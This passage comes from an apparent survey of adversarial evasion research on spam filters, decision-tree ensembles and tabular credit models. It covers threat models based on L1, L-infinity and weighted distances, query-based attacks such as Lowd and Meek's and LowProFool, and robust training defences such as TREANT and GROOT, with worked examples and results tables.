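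The two attackers also call for different defences. Biggio and Roli describe early spam filters designed to have more even weights, so that a spammer would have to change more words. A filter with 100 weights of 0.1 and a filter with a single weight of 1 both have weights with an L2 length of 1. If changing any feature by one unit costs 1, an L1 attacker with a budget of 1 can lower the first filter's score by 0.1 and the second's by 1. An l-infinity attacker with the same budget can lower the first score by 10 and the second by 1. For a given L2 length, even weights are therefore the best choice against the L1 attacker and the worst against the l-infinity attacker.

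### Finding the cheapest change by sending test emails

Lowd and Meek's attacker learns about the filter by sending emails to a test account and seeing which ones it blocks. For continuous features, the attack works as follows:

1. Start with a spam email and change its features one by one to match a legitimate email, until the filter lets it through. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight.
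2. Adjust that feature until the email is almost exactly at the threshold.
3. Change each other feature separately to see how far it must move to change the filter's decision, which reveals its relative weight.
4. Change the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost in the original spam email until it passes.

The attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

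With yes-or-no features, even finding out whether a given word can affect the decision is NP-complete. Lowd and Meek nevertheless found an efficient attack for the case where all changes cost the same. It starts with a legitimate email and makes it more like the spam email, by undoing one difference or replacing two with one, as long as the filter still lets it through. When no such step remains, the email has at most twice as many changes from the spam email as the minimum needed to evade the filter. If an evasion with fewer than half as many changes existed, the attack could still replace the two least useful changes in the current email with that evasion's most useful one.

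Lowd and Meek tested this attack on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. With 23,000 dictionary words to choose from, the median successful attack changed 23 words against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. They attribute the difference to the maximum entropy filter's larger number of heavy weights, which is consistent with the argument for even weights. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the attack couldn't find a first word that mattered. In more than half of the remaining runs, the cost was within 17% of the minimum, and it was never more than 50% above it.

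The median attack also needed 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy, which an email provider would probably notice. When the attacker had only 1,000 random words to choose from, the medians fell to 23,000 and 9,000 queries, but the number of changed words rose to 31 and 12. Lowd and Meek designed the attack to be easy to analyse, and they say that knowledge of the domain can greatly reduce the number of queries.

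### Beyond linear filters

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the continuous case to filters whose blocked or allowed inputs form a convex set, which is a set that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Many anomaly detectors have this property, such as those that accept everything within a sphere around normal behaviour.

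The one-feature result still holds if the blocked set is convex. Each corner of the weighted L1 ball changes a single feature, and if the filter blocks every corner, it also blocks the rest of the ball by convexity. The attacker therefore only has to test the corners, two per feature, and can search for the lowest cost at which one passes. Features that the attacker can't change have infinite cost, so the search leaves them out.

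In a longer version, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson and colleagues show that other norms can be much harder for such an attacker. With 100 features, an L1 ball has 200 corners, but an l-infinity box has 2¹⁰⁰, and the filter might let through only one of them. In the worst case, the number of queries needed to guarantee an l-infinity cost less than twice the minimum grows exponentially with the number of features. For L2, guaranteeing a cost within 10% of the minimum can take more than 10³⁷ queries with 100 features.

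These bounds apply when the blocked set is convex, whether or not the allowed set is. If the allowed set is convex, as it also is for a linear filter, a randomised search works for L1, L2 and l-infinity, and the number of queries it needs grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features. An attacker with gradients can work easily within the l-infinity box, for example by using PGD, but the box can be very hard to work with for an attacker who only sees whether an email gets through.

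Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can query any point in the feature space, but they acknowledge that it is generally difficult to write an email with the chosen feature values, as a real spammer must.

### Swapping one word for another

Assigning a cost to each feature can also overstate how much a change hurts the attacker. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), give the example of replacing "money" with "cash", which barely weakens the spammer's message. If each word is a separate yes-or-no feature with a cost of 1, the swap costs 2, because one word disappears and another appears. One-hot encoding double-counts a change of employment status on the loan application in the same way.

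Li and Vorobeychik group features that can stand in for each other, such as synonyms or spellings that differ by a letter or two. Their cost function uses the lowest-cost match within each group, so swapping equivalent words adds no cost. In their tests on Enron emails, attacks had much lower costs than under Lowd and Meek's cost function, and larger groups widened the difference. A threat model without swaps therefore underestimates how often a spammer can evade the filter within a given cost limit.

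Dalvi and colleagues had partly avoided this problem in their synonym test, where each feature was a position in the email holding one word, so replacing a word was a single change with its own cost. Zero-cost swaps are a problem for Nelson and colleagues' search because an attacker can change a zero-cost feature by any amount, so the set of emails within the attacker's cost limit is no longer bounded.

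Swapping words is especially useful against filters that track only a few informative words, since the spammer can choose substitutes that the filter ignores. Dropping uninformative words normally helps a filter generalise, but Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier with different numbers of features and found that the best number tended to be higher when an attacker was present.

The simpler of two defences replaces each group of equivalent words with a single feature that records whether any of them is present, so swapping them no longer changes the input. It often did much better than earlier game-based defences on the Enron emails but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. The other defence trains a linear filter against simulated attackers with limits on both cost and queries. It had clearly lower error than the alternatives on both email collections and on a set of internet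 advertisements.

Replacing words helps a spammer only if good substitutes exist. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, attacked six neural filters by altering the words that contributed most to a spam verdict. On Enron emails, deleting these words lowered the accuracy of one filter, a recurrent network, from 98.6% to 65.4%, and inserting stray letters into them lowered it to 64.4%. Replacing them with synonyms lowered it only to 96.3%, partly because many of the words had no synonyms. Deletion and stray letters lowered accuracy by similar amounts, but accuracy doesn't measure an attack's value to the spammer, who may gain little from getting past the filter after deleting the words that sell the product.

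## Decision trees on tables and a separate range for each feature

A decision tree classifies a row through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. An income below 76,000 might send a loan application down the left branch and a higher income down the right one, where the next test is on savings. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds a prediction. Most practical models add up the outputs of many trees. A random forest trains its trees independently, while boosting adds them one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) note in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published on the blog of the competition site Kaggle in 2015 used the boosting package XGBoost.

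PGD doesn't work on decision trees. Their output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Researchers had to find other attacks, and the l-infinity norm was convenient for these.

### Why a box suits a tree

The rows that end in a given leaf form a box, because each test on the way there limits one feature from above or below. An l-infinity ball is also a box, and two boxes overlap exactly when their ranges overlap in every feature. One can therefore determine whether an attacker can reach a leaf by checking each feature separately.

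Suppose a loan applicant has an income of 60,000 and savings of 10,000, and a leaf requires at least 76,000 in income and 16,000 in savings. If incomes run from 0 to 200,000 and savings from 0 to 100,000, the applicant is 0.08 of the range away in income and 0.06 away in savings. An l-infinity budget of 0.08 is enough to reach the leaf. The attacker needs 0.1 under L2 and 0.14 under L1, because these norms combine the two changes.

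The choice of norm makes little difference for a finished tree, since one can measure the distance to every leaf under any norm. It matters more in training, when the tree is built one split at a time. Under l-infinity, only rows within ε of the new threshold can change sides. Under L1, whether a row can change sides also depends on how much of the budget the attacker has already used on earlier splits. Chen and colleagues call the l-infinity ball natural for trees because a split usually tests a single feature. This argument is based on the model's structure, not on what people notice or what a change costs an attacker.

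The l-infinity norm also does not determine how to scale the features. If a column is rescaled, the tree's thresholds scale with it and its predictions stay the same. But a budget of 0.1 then allows larger or smaller changes to the original values, so the same tree can have a different robust accuracy.

### Three one-split trees under two budgets

A stump is a decision tree with a single test. Suppose a bank adds up the risk scores from three stumps and refuses a loan if the total is above 0. Years in the current job run from 0 to 40, and the other ranges are as before.

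| Feature | Applicant | Threshold | Scaled distance | Score below threshold | Score at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60,000 | 76,000 | 0.08 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Savings | 10,000 | 16,000 | 0.06 | +1 | −1 |
| Years in job | 3 | 5 | 0.05 | +1 | −1 |

The applicant scores 3.5, so the bank refuses the loan. With an l-infinity budget of 0.1, the attacker can cross all three thresholds. The score then falls to −3.5 and the bank approves the loan. Finding this attack takes three separate comparisons.

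With an L1 budget of 0.1, the attacker can cross only one threshold. Raising income helps most, but it leaves the score at 0.5 and the bank still refuses. A budget of 0.11 is enough to cross the thresholds for both savings and years in the job, which brings the score to −0.5. An attacker who started with income would have only 0.03 left and would fail. The attacker therefore has to compare combinations of changes, as in the spammer's knapsack problem.

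The smallest successful attack changes two features and measures 0.06 in l-infinity, 0.078 in L2 and 0.11 in L1.

### Exact attacks by integer programming

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, find the smallest successful change to a row with a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. They build it as follows:

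1. Create a variable for each threshold test, equal to 1 if the altered row passes the test and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Require the answers to be consistent. An income below 50,000, for example, must also be below 76,000.
3. Create a variable for each leaf, and require exactly one active leaf per tree, in agreement with the tests on its path.
4. Require the active leaves to add up to a score on the other side of the decision threshold.
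5. Minimise the distance from the original row.

The distance is easy to write down because the model's output is constant between neighbouring thresholds. A feature that has to enter a new interval moves only to its nearest edge, so each interval has a fixed distance. For L0, L1 and squared L2, the program adds these distances up over the features. For l-infinity, it minimises one extra variable that no feature's distance may exceed. The program can also give each feature its own weight under L0, or require a one-hot encoded row to keep exactly one category, which rules out fractional values such as 70% employed.

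Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding an input that an ensemble assigns to a given class is NP-complete, even with no limit on distance. Commercial software still solved the programs for a boosted model with 1,000 trees and a random forest with 80, both trained to tell MNIST 2s from 6s. Each model misclassified at most 0.25% of test images, but the two were the easiest of seven models to fool under all four measures.

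To defend the boosted model, Kantchelian and colleagues added altered images to the training data in every boosting round, changing at most 28 pixels per image. The new model was harder to fool under L0 than any of the others and lost no accuracy. However, it was easier to fool than the undefended model under L1, L2 and l-infinity.

### Which norms make a certificate hard

An attack on a sum of stumps is much simpler under l-infinity. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, group the stumps by feature, find the worst output that each group can reach within the budget, and add up the results. The answer is exact because moving one feature never limits how far another can move. For T stumps, the running time grows as T log T, mostly because the thresholds must be sorted.

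Deeper trees can be checked by finding the worst leaf that an attacker can reach in each tree and adding up their values. The total can overstate what the attacker can do, because one tree's worst leaf may need a higher income and another's a lower one, and no single row reaches both. But if the total still favours the correct class, the prediction is certain to hold.

In *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard it is to verify robustness exactly under norms other than ℓ∞.

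| Model | l-infinity | L0 | L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | fast | fast | fast |
| Sum of stumps | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Sum of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

L0 is easy for stumps because it doesn't matter how far a feature moves. The attacker's best choice is to change the features that can lower the score the most, up to the number the budget allows. In the loan example, changing one feature can lower the score by up to 3, and changing two can lower it by up to 5. Under L1 and L2, distance matters again, so the knapsack problem returns. Wang and colleagues approximate the answer by rounding distances to a grid. Their L1 bounds almost matched the exact results and took between 1/40 and 1/120 of the time.

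Boxes have another advantage when several deep trees vote together. If every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a common point, so checking the boxes in pairs is enough to tell whether an attacker can reach a particular leaf in each tree at once. This can fail with an L1 ball, which can overlap every leaf, while the leaves overlap one another, without any point common to all. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by intersecting the leaves first and then measuring the distance to the resulting box.

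They also tested stumps that had been trained to resist l-infinity changes. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, an attacker who could change a single feature by any amount could make the model wrong on every test row. On a breast cancer dataset, the attacker could do this on 95.6% of test rows. The training budgets were 0.05 and 0.3, so training had not covered such large changes. This gap is serious for tables because a false entry in one column can be as large as the attacker likes.

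### One radius for every feature

Chen and colleagues account for the l-infinity box during training. Their method picks the split that best separates the classes after an attacker has moved every row within ε of the threshold to the worse side, whereas ordinary training picks the best split for the unmodified data. In their ten-point example, the usual split classifies eight points correctly, but an attacker can make it wrong on all ten. Another split gets seven right whatever the attacker does.

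If 20 rows lie close to a threshold, the attacker can split them between its two sides in about a million ways. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four: leaving the rows alone, moving them all left, moving them all right, and swapping the two sides.

Robust training increased the average l-infinity change that an attack needed to fool a model by a factor of between 1.15 and 2.32 on eight non-image datasets, and by a factor of 5.18 on MNIST. A likely reason for the difference is that most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, which leaves a wide gap between the two where a tree can place a threshold. Columns such as income have no such gap. Robust training sometimes lowered accuracy on clean data, for example from 96.5% to 88.0% on cod-rna, a genetics dataset.

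Andriushchenko and Hein trained trees to minimise their own bound instead of checking four cases. The table gives the robust error, the share of test rows that a model gets wrong when the attacker makes the best possible change. All three datasets have numerical features scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Ordinary boosted trees | Chen and colleagues | Andriushchenko and Hein |
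|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 81.0% | 13.1% | 6.6% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 55.2% | 40.3% | 35.7% |
| cod-rna, 0.025 | 37.6% | 24.2% | 21.3% |

Across the eight two-class datasets they tested, the quick bound for their own trees was at most half a percentage point above the exact error. The method also gave reasonable results on CIFAR-10, certifying 25.3% of images at 8/255, compared with 32.24% for the certified network on the RobustBench leaderboard. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the defence puts nearly all thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, while ordinary trees often split close to 0 or 1, where a slight change in brightness can move a pixel across the threshold.

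The budgets in the table differ by a factor of 12 between datasets, but within each dataset every feature has the same budget. Chen and colleagues mention that one could skip the scaling and give each feature its own radius in its own units, but they don't do this in their experiments.

### Rewriting rules and a total budget

*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) replaces the distance with a list of rules, which can also cover categorical features and features that change in only one direction. Each rule specifies a feature, the values to which it applies, the change it allows and its cost. A rule for the loan data might let an applicant with an income between 40,000 and 80,000 raise it by up to 5,000 at a cost of 3. The attacker can apply rules in any order and more than once, as long as the total cost stays within a budget.

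For a census dataset in which the model predicts income, they wrote six rules:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| "Never worked" becomes "works without pay" | 1 |
| "Divorced" or "separated" becomes "never married" | 1 |
| Any occupation becomes "other service" | 1 |
| Education falls by one level | 20 |
| Capital gain rises by up to $2,000 | 50 |
| Weekly working hours rise by up to 4 | 100 |

With a budget of 120, the attacker can lower education by one level and add either four working hours or $4,000 of capital gain. Adding both the hours and the capital gain would require a budget of 150.

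The TREANT training algorithm records how much of the budget the attacker has already used to push each row down a branch, so only the rest is available at later splits. It also constrains the predictions at later splits so that they don't help the attacker. In an example with seven rows, an ordinary split has a loss of 2, which an attack raises to 5. Choosing the predictions with the attack in mind lowers the loss under attack to 3.7. Splitting one branch again without the constraint would raise it to 3.75, because the attacker would then do better by leaving one row where it started. With the constraint, the loss falls to 3.

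Calzavara and colleagues compared forests of such trees with two earlier defences using ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. They trained each defence with the same budget that the attacker had.

| Dataset and budget | Adversarial boosting | Chen and colleagues | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 120 | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
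| Wine quality, 120 | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit card default, 60 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

Adversarial boosting is the defence by Kantchelian and colleagues, but here it uses stronger attacks in training. With the smallest budgets, it did about as well as TREANT on the census and wine data. Part of TREANT's lead may also come from using random forests, since ordinary forests withstood these attacks better than ordinary boosted trees.

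The rules are less convincing than the algorithm, which would work equally well with better ones. Calzavara and colleagues chose which features to attack based on their importance and distribution, and they give no source for the costs. In the credit card data, the attacker can improve a customer's repayment record and raise the credit limit. The bank keeps both figures, so a customer would have to tamper with its records to change them.

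### A range for each feature

The rules also require a lot of computation. TREANT's running time can double with every rule added, and it runs a numerical solver for each split it considers. In *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2020) dropped the costs and kept the separate limits. Their algorithm, GROOT, takes two numbers per feature, the most it can decrease and the most it can increase. Setting both to zero fixes the feature, and an infinite limit lets it move freely in that direction.

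For the loan applicant, a bank might allow income to rise by up to 20,000 and savings by up to 5,000, but allow no change to the years in the job, because it checks those with the employer. The attacker can then cross the income threshold but neither of the others, so the score stays at 0.5 and the bank refuses the loan.

The perturbation set is still a box, so each split depends only on the range of the feature it tests. Chen and colleagues search for a bad arrangement by moving rows near the split one at a time, whereas Vos and Verwer derived a formula for the worst case and round its result to whole rows. This made their method, GROOT, about a hundred times faster than TREANT on average. A user can also specify that only one class attacks and what share of that class will try. In fraud detection, for example, honest customers have no reason to look like fraudsters.

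The main experiment uses the ordinary l-infinity ball rather than these options. On 14 datasets, Vos and Verwer let every feature move by up to 0.1 in either direction. Under attack, GROOT and TREANT each classified an average of 77% of rows correctly, compared with 75% for Chen and colleagues' method and 56% for ordinary trees. To make the comparison fair, Vos and Verwer gave TREANT's attacker a budget large enough to allow a change at every level of the tree, so the budget never limited the attack. They acknowledge that these datasets weren't collected to study attacks, and they name fraud and intrusion detection as the next step.

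*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) bases the ranges on what it costs an attacker to raise or lower each feature. A Twitter spammer, for example, can delete old tweets in minutes but can't make a new account older. On benchmark datasets, the change needed to fool a model was larger than with earlier robust training, by an average factor of 1.25 for boosted trees and 1.7 for random forests. On Twitter spam, with ranges based on costs, the cost to an attacker who adapted to the defence was 10.6 times the cost of attacking the baseline model. This gain depends on how accurately the attacker's costs were estimated.

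### Numbers and categories in one certificate

Ranges don't suit categories, which have no order. GROOT can split categories into groups, but it searches every possible grouping, and the number of groupings doubles with each additional category. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) sets separate budgets for numerical and categorical features. Its certificate covers every row whose numerical features lie within a given radius of the original's under a chosen norm and whose categories differ in at most a given number of columns.

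The method uses randomized smoothing for the numerical features. With stumps, it can compute the exact distribution of the ensemble's output under the noise instead of sampling noisy copies, so the guarantee is certain and not just highly probable. It adds no noise to the categorical features. For those, it finds the largest drop in the output that the allowed number of category changes can cause, shifts the whole distribution down by that amount, and checks whether the original class still wins.

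For the loan data, a certificate might allow an L1 change of 0.1 in the numerical features and one change of category. With separate limits, nobody has to decide what change in income is equivalent to a switch from "employed" to "self-employed", which one-hot encoding had settled by accident. In return, the attacker can use both limits in full, but can't exceed one by staying below the other.

### What independent ranges leave out

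The main objection to separate ranges is that they don't limit the attacker's total spending. Suppose the bank allows for false claims of up to 20,000 in income, 6,000 in savings and two years in the job, because an applicant could afford to forge any one of the three documents. The box then also includes an applicant who forges all three. That applicant scores −3.5, while one who can afford only a single forgery scores at least 0.5 and is refused.

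The gap between the L1 ball and a box that contains it grows with the number of features. To contain every change with an L1 size of at most ε, the box has to allow changes of up to ε in each of the n features, so its corners have an L1 size of nε. With ten features, the L1 ball fills about 1/3,600,000 of the box's volume. A certificate for the whole box is also valid for the L1 ball. But the model then has to withstand changes that exceed the attacker's budget, which may reduce its accuracy.

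Wang and colleagues' results give some idea of how much error rises when stumps are trained against a larger set of perturbations than the attacker can use. In four of their comparisons, they trained one set of stumps against an l-infinity budget and another against an L1 budget of the same size, so the l-infinity box contained the L1 ball. Compared with training against the ball, training against the box raised the error on clean data by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points and the error under L1 attack by 0.1 to 3.2 points. These increases are modest, but three of the four comparisons used images rather than tables.

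The problem is much worse when an attacker can change any one feature completely, but not all of them at once. A box that allows this contains every possible row, so the only robust model is one that always gives the same answer. A smaller box excludes the largest changes to a single feature. On the breast cancer data, Wang and colleagues tested an L1 budget of 1, enough to move one feature across its entire scale. Stumps trained against an l-infinity budget of 0.3 had an error of 99.3% under this attack, compared with 35.8% for stumps trained against the L1 budget.

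A separate range for each feature is the right model when the limit on one feature doesn't depend on changes to the others. If a bank checks each column separately and ignores discrepancies of up to 5%, an applicant can exaggerate every figure by 5% at no extra cost. Separate ranges don't fit when each false figure needs its own forged document, because the costs add up.

Several methods do track the total cost or distance across features. TREANT carries the budget already used down the tree, and Wang and colleagues do the same with distance when they train trees against L1 or L2 attacks. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) translates a tree into a computer program and analyses it to certify predictions against an attacker with a fixed budget and a cost for each rule. The integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues can minimise any linear cost,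 so trees trained with separate ranges can also be tested against an attacker whose changes all count toward a total.

*Boundary on the Table* (2025), which introduces an attack on tabular models, describes the general problem in terms of the cost of a change, its usefulness to the attacker, and constraints such as fixed categories. This definition of the attack accounts for the total cost of the changes, but a defender who trains trees against it still has to consider combinations of changes, which a separate range for each feature was meant to make unnecessary.

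## Credit data and distances weighted by what an expert would notice

Ranges and costs describe what an attacker can change or afford, but an applicant who lies on a loan form may also have to avoid making a loan officer suspicious. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, tried to measure this risk as a distance, so that tables would have an equivalent of an imperceptible change to a photograph.

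They assume that an expert looks closely at a few columns, such as income, and hardly at others, such as the number of pets. An attacker should therefore leave income alone and lie about the pets, even if that takes a much larger change.

### How LowProFool works

Their attack, LowProFool (short for "low profile"), gives each feature a weight vᵢ for how likely an expert is to check it. The size of a change δ is its weighted L2 length:

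√( (v₁δ₁)² + (v₂δ₂)² + … + (vₙδₙ)² )

Ballet and colleagues had no records of what experts check, so they took the weights from the data. Each vᵢ is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between feature i and the label, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line. They then rescaled the weights to a total L2 length of 1. The attack looks for a change that makes the following sum small:

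L(x + δ, t) + λ · (weighted length of δ)

Here t is the label the attacker wants, L is the model's loss for that label, and λ sets how much visibility counts against success. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with no change.
2. Compute the gradient of the sum and take a small step downhill.
3. Clip every feature to the lowest and highest value in its column.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
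5. Of all the rows along the way that the model gave the label t, return the one with the smallest weighted length.

Clipping prevents a negative age, but it treats each column separately and can't detect two values that contradict each other.

The attack works best when the model relies on features that the expert ignores. For a linear model with weights wᵢ and distance weights vᵢ, the smallest weighted change that moves the score by a given amount shifts each feature in proportion to wᵢ/vᵢ². If two features matter equally to the model but one has a tenth of the other's correlation with the label, the attack moves it 100 times as far. Changing a feature with no correlation would add nothing to the distance, so Ballet and colleagues require every vᵢ to be positive.

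### A small change that becomes the larger one

Suppose income has a correlation of 0.4 with repayment, and years at the current address a correlation of 0.1. Rescaled, the weights are 0.97 and 0.24. Incomes again run from 0 to 200,000, and years run from 0 to 30. The bank's linear model adds 2 points for a rise in income across its whole range and 1 point for a rise in years across theirs, and the applicant is 0.2 points short. Each of these changes is just enough:

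| Change | Income | Years at address | L2 | Weighted L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | +20,000 | none | 0.10 | 0.097 |
| Address only | none | +6 | 0.20 | 0.049 |
| Smallest in L2 | +16,000 | +1.2 | 0.089 | 0.078 |
| Smallest in weighted L2 | +4,000 | +4.8 | 0.161 | 0.043 |

The lie about income is half the size of the lie about the address in ordinary L2, but twice its size with the weights. The best attack under the weighted distance still exaggerates income a little, because the first few thousand add almost nothing to that distance.

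### Results on four credit datasets

Ballet and colleagues attacked small neural networks on four public credit datasets, with 250 test rows each. They dropped columns whose categories have no natural order, so no attack could change an applicant from "employed" to "self-employed", and they treated the remaining discrete columns as continuous. They compared LowProFool with DeepFool, which minimises the ordinary L2 length, and averaged the distances over successful attacks.

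| Dataset | Success, LowProFool | Success, DeepFool | Weighted L2, LowProFool | Weighted L2, DeepFool | Weighted L2 to nearest real row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94.0% | 100% | 0.039 | 0.076 | 0.091 |
| Credit card default | 85.6% | 99.6% | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| Australian Credit | 96.8% | 100% | 0.210 | 0.263 | 0.055 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% | 99.6% | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.062 |

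LowProFool's changes were 20% to 60% smaller in weighted L2 but about 1.7 times as large in ordinary L2. Each attack did better on the quantity it minimises, which shows that the search works but not that a loan officer would miss the changes. The averages favour LowProFool slightly because they leave out the rows on which it failed, which probably needed the largest changes.

The last column shows that on three datasets, the altered application was closer to the original than any other real application was. On Australian Credit, it was almost four times as far from the original as the nearest real application, so the change is hard to call imperceptible even by the attack's own measure.

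### Weighting the fields that staff check

Correlation stands in for two things at once, namely what the expert checks and what matters for the decision. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, a team at Sony working on fraud detection, separated them. In their norm, the weight of a feature is

αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv]

where h is 1 if staff check the field and 0 if they don't, v is the feature's importance to the model, and α and β set the balance. With α and β both at 0.5, the weights look like this:

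| | Important to the model (v = 0.8) | Unimportant (v = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff check it | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Staff don't check it | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The bottom row shows that the distance measures more than visibility. Staff ignore both fields, but changing the unimportant one counts four times as much, because Cartella and colleagues want to steer the attack away from changes that achieve nothing.

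They tested the norm on German Credit with a boosted tree model, treating refused applications as frauds. They assumed that staff check 10 of the 20 fields and that an applicant can't change four of the fields, such as age and credit history. They adapted three attacks that only query the model and ran them on the 82 risky applications that the model had correctly refused. All three attacks succeeded on every application.

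| Attack | Checked fields changed, ordinary norm | With the new norm | With the new norm and fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

With the new norm, Boundary Attack changed fewer than three fields per application that staff would check, down from about seven. For ZOO, which already changed few fields, the benefit nearly disappeared once some fields were held fixed. In one case, ZOO got an application accepted by changing only the status of the applicant's checking account, which a bank can look up if it holds the account.

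### Few columns and a learned distance

Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020) object in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* that correlation with the label is a poor model of an expert's knowledge. They also object to L2 because columns differ so much in scale. They prefer L0, reasoning that someone who has to make the changes in real life wants to make as few as possible.

To handle categories, a neural network turns each row into a short list of continuous numbers, called an embedding. Training pulls rows with the same label together and pushes rows with different labels apart. A second network predicts the label from the embedding. The attack repeatedly picks the changeable feature with the strongest effect on the prediction, adjusts all the features picked so far, and moves each one to a valid value for its column. It aims to raise the loss while keeping the new row's embedding close to the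 original's.

| Dataset | Features | Success | Average number changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit loans | 52 | 98.2% | 2.3 |
| Intensive-care patients | 126 | 94.4% | 3.5 |
| Airbnb prices | 157 | 99.8% | 5.3 |

These attacks targeted networks that Mathov and colleagues had built as stand-ins. When the researchers passed the altered loan applications to tree models trained on the same data, 36% to 38% still worked. The rate was 42% to 48% when the attack picked features by their importance to the tree model.

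The embedding is meant to keep altered rows plausible. But it learns from the labels, so two loan applications are close if they resemble each other in ways that predict default, whether or not a person would find them similar. Mathov and colleagues define a plausible row as one with a high enough joint probability given its label, but enforce this only column by column. They give the example of a birth year later than the death year, which their projection step would allow if each year is valid on its own.

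### Stretching and tilting the ball

The same kind of weighting can shape the perturbation set for adversarial training. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the norm ball with the set of changes that satisfy

‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where Ω is a matrix. If Ω is the identity, this is the ordinary ball. If Ω has entries only on its diagonal, it stretches or shrinks the ball along each feature, and a larger entry leaves that feature less room. Other matrices also tilt the ball, so that some combinations of changes get more room than others.

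For the diagonal, they use either correlations with the label or Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's output. But they use the inverse of these values, which allows larger changes to features that matter more. In the example with income and address, this swaps the two weights. The distance for the income lie of 20,000 falls from 0.097 to 0.024, and the distance for the address lie of six years rises from 0.049 to 0.194. The same two correlations can therefore support opposite threat models, depending on whether one expects attackers to hide from a reader or to target the most influential features.

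For the tilted ball, Erdemir and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. For two features with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the squared distance is

(δ₁² − 2ρδ₁δ₂ + δ₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

In the German data, the amount of credit and the repayment period have a correlation of 0.62, because people take longer to repay larger loans. Changes of one standard deviation then have these sizes:

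| Change | L0 | L2 | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and period both up | 2 | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| Only the amount up | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Amount up, period down | 2 | 1.41 | 2.29 |

Under the Mahalanobis distance, changing both columns in the usual direction counts as a smaller change than changing only one. Mathov and colleagues' L0 ranks the two changes in the opposite order. A reader who compares columns with each other would favour the Mahalanobis distance, while one who checks each field separately would favour L0.

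### Training on the reshaped ball

Erdemir and colleagues trained networks with PGD on ordinary and reshaped balls, choosing budgets so that the training perturbations had about the same average L2 length. They perturbed only the rows that an attacker would want to disguise, such as bad credit risks. They then tested the networks against other researchers' attacks, using LowProFool on German Credit. The table shows the share of attacked rows that each network still caught.

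| Data and average L2 length in training | No adversarial training | Ordinary ball | Correlation weights | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, 0.3 | 60.0% | 66.4% | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| Twitter spam, 0.3 | 17.5% | 58.3% | 65.0% | 67.9% |
| Windows malware, 11 | 73.0% | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| PDF malware, 1 | 11.1% | 87.4% | not reported | 92.9% |

The Mahalanobis column uses the covariance of the class that the attacker wants to imitate. On German Credit, its largest lead at any training size is 2.6 points, or about four of the 155 attacked applications. These networks classified only 64% to 70% of unaltered applications correctly, and approving everyone in the dataset would be right 70% of the time. The spam results are stronger, although at a training size of 0.7 the Mahalanobis version fell half a point below the ordinary ball.

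Erdemir and colleagues were surprised that correlation weights were not consistently the best defence against LowProFool, which also uses correlations. This may be because LowProFool makes its largest changes to the features where their training allows the smallest.

On Windows malware, knowing which features the test attacks can alter helped more than any of these statistics. At the largest training size, a network trained on changes to only those features caught 95.8% of attacks, compared with 88.4% for the ordinary ball and at most 89.7% for the weighted and tilted ones.

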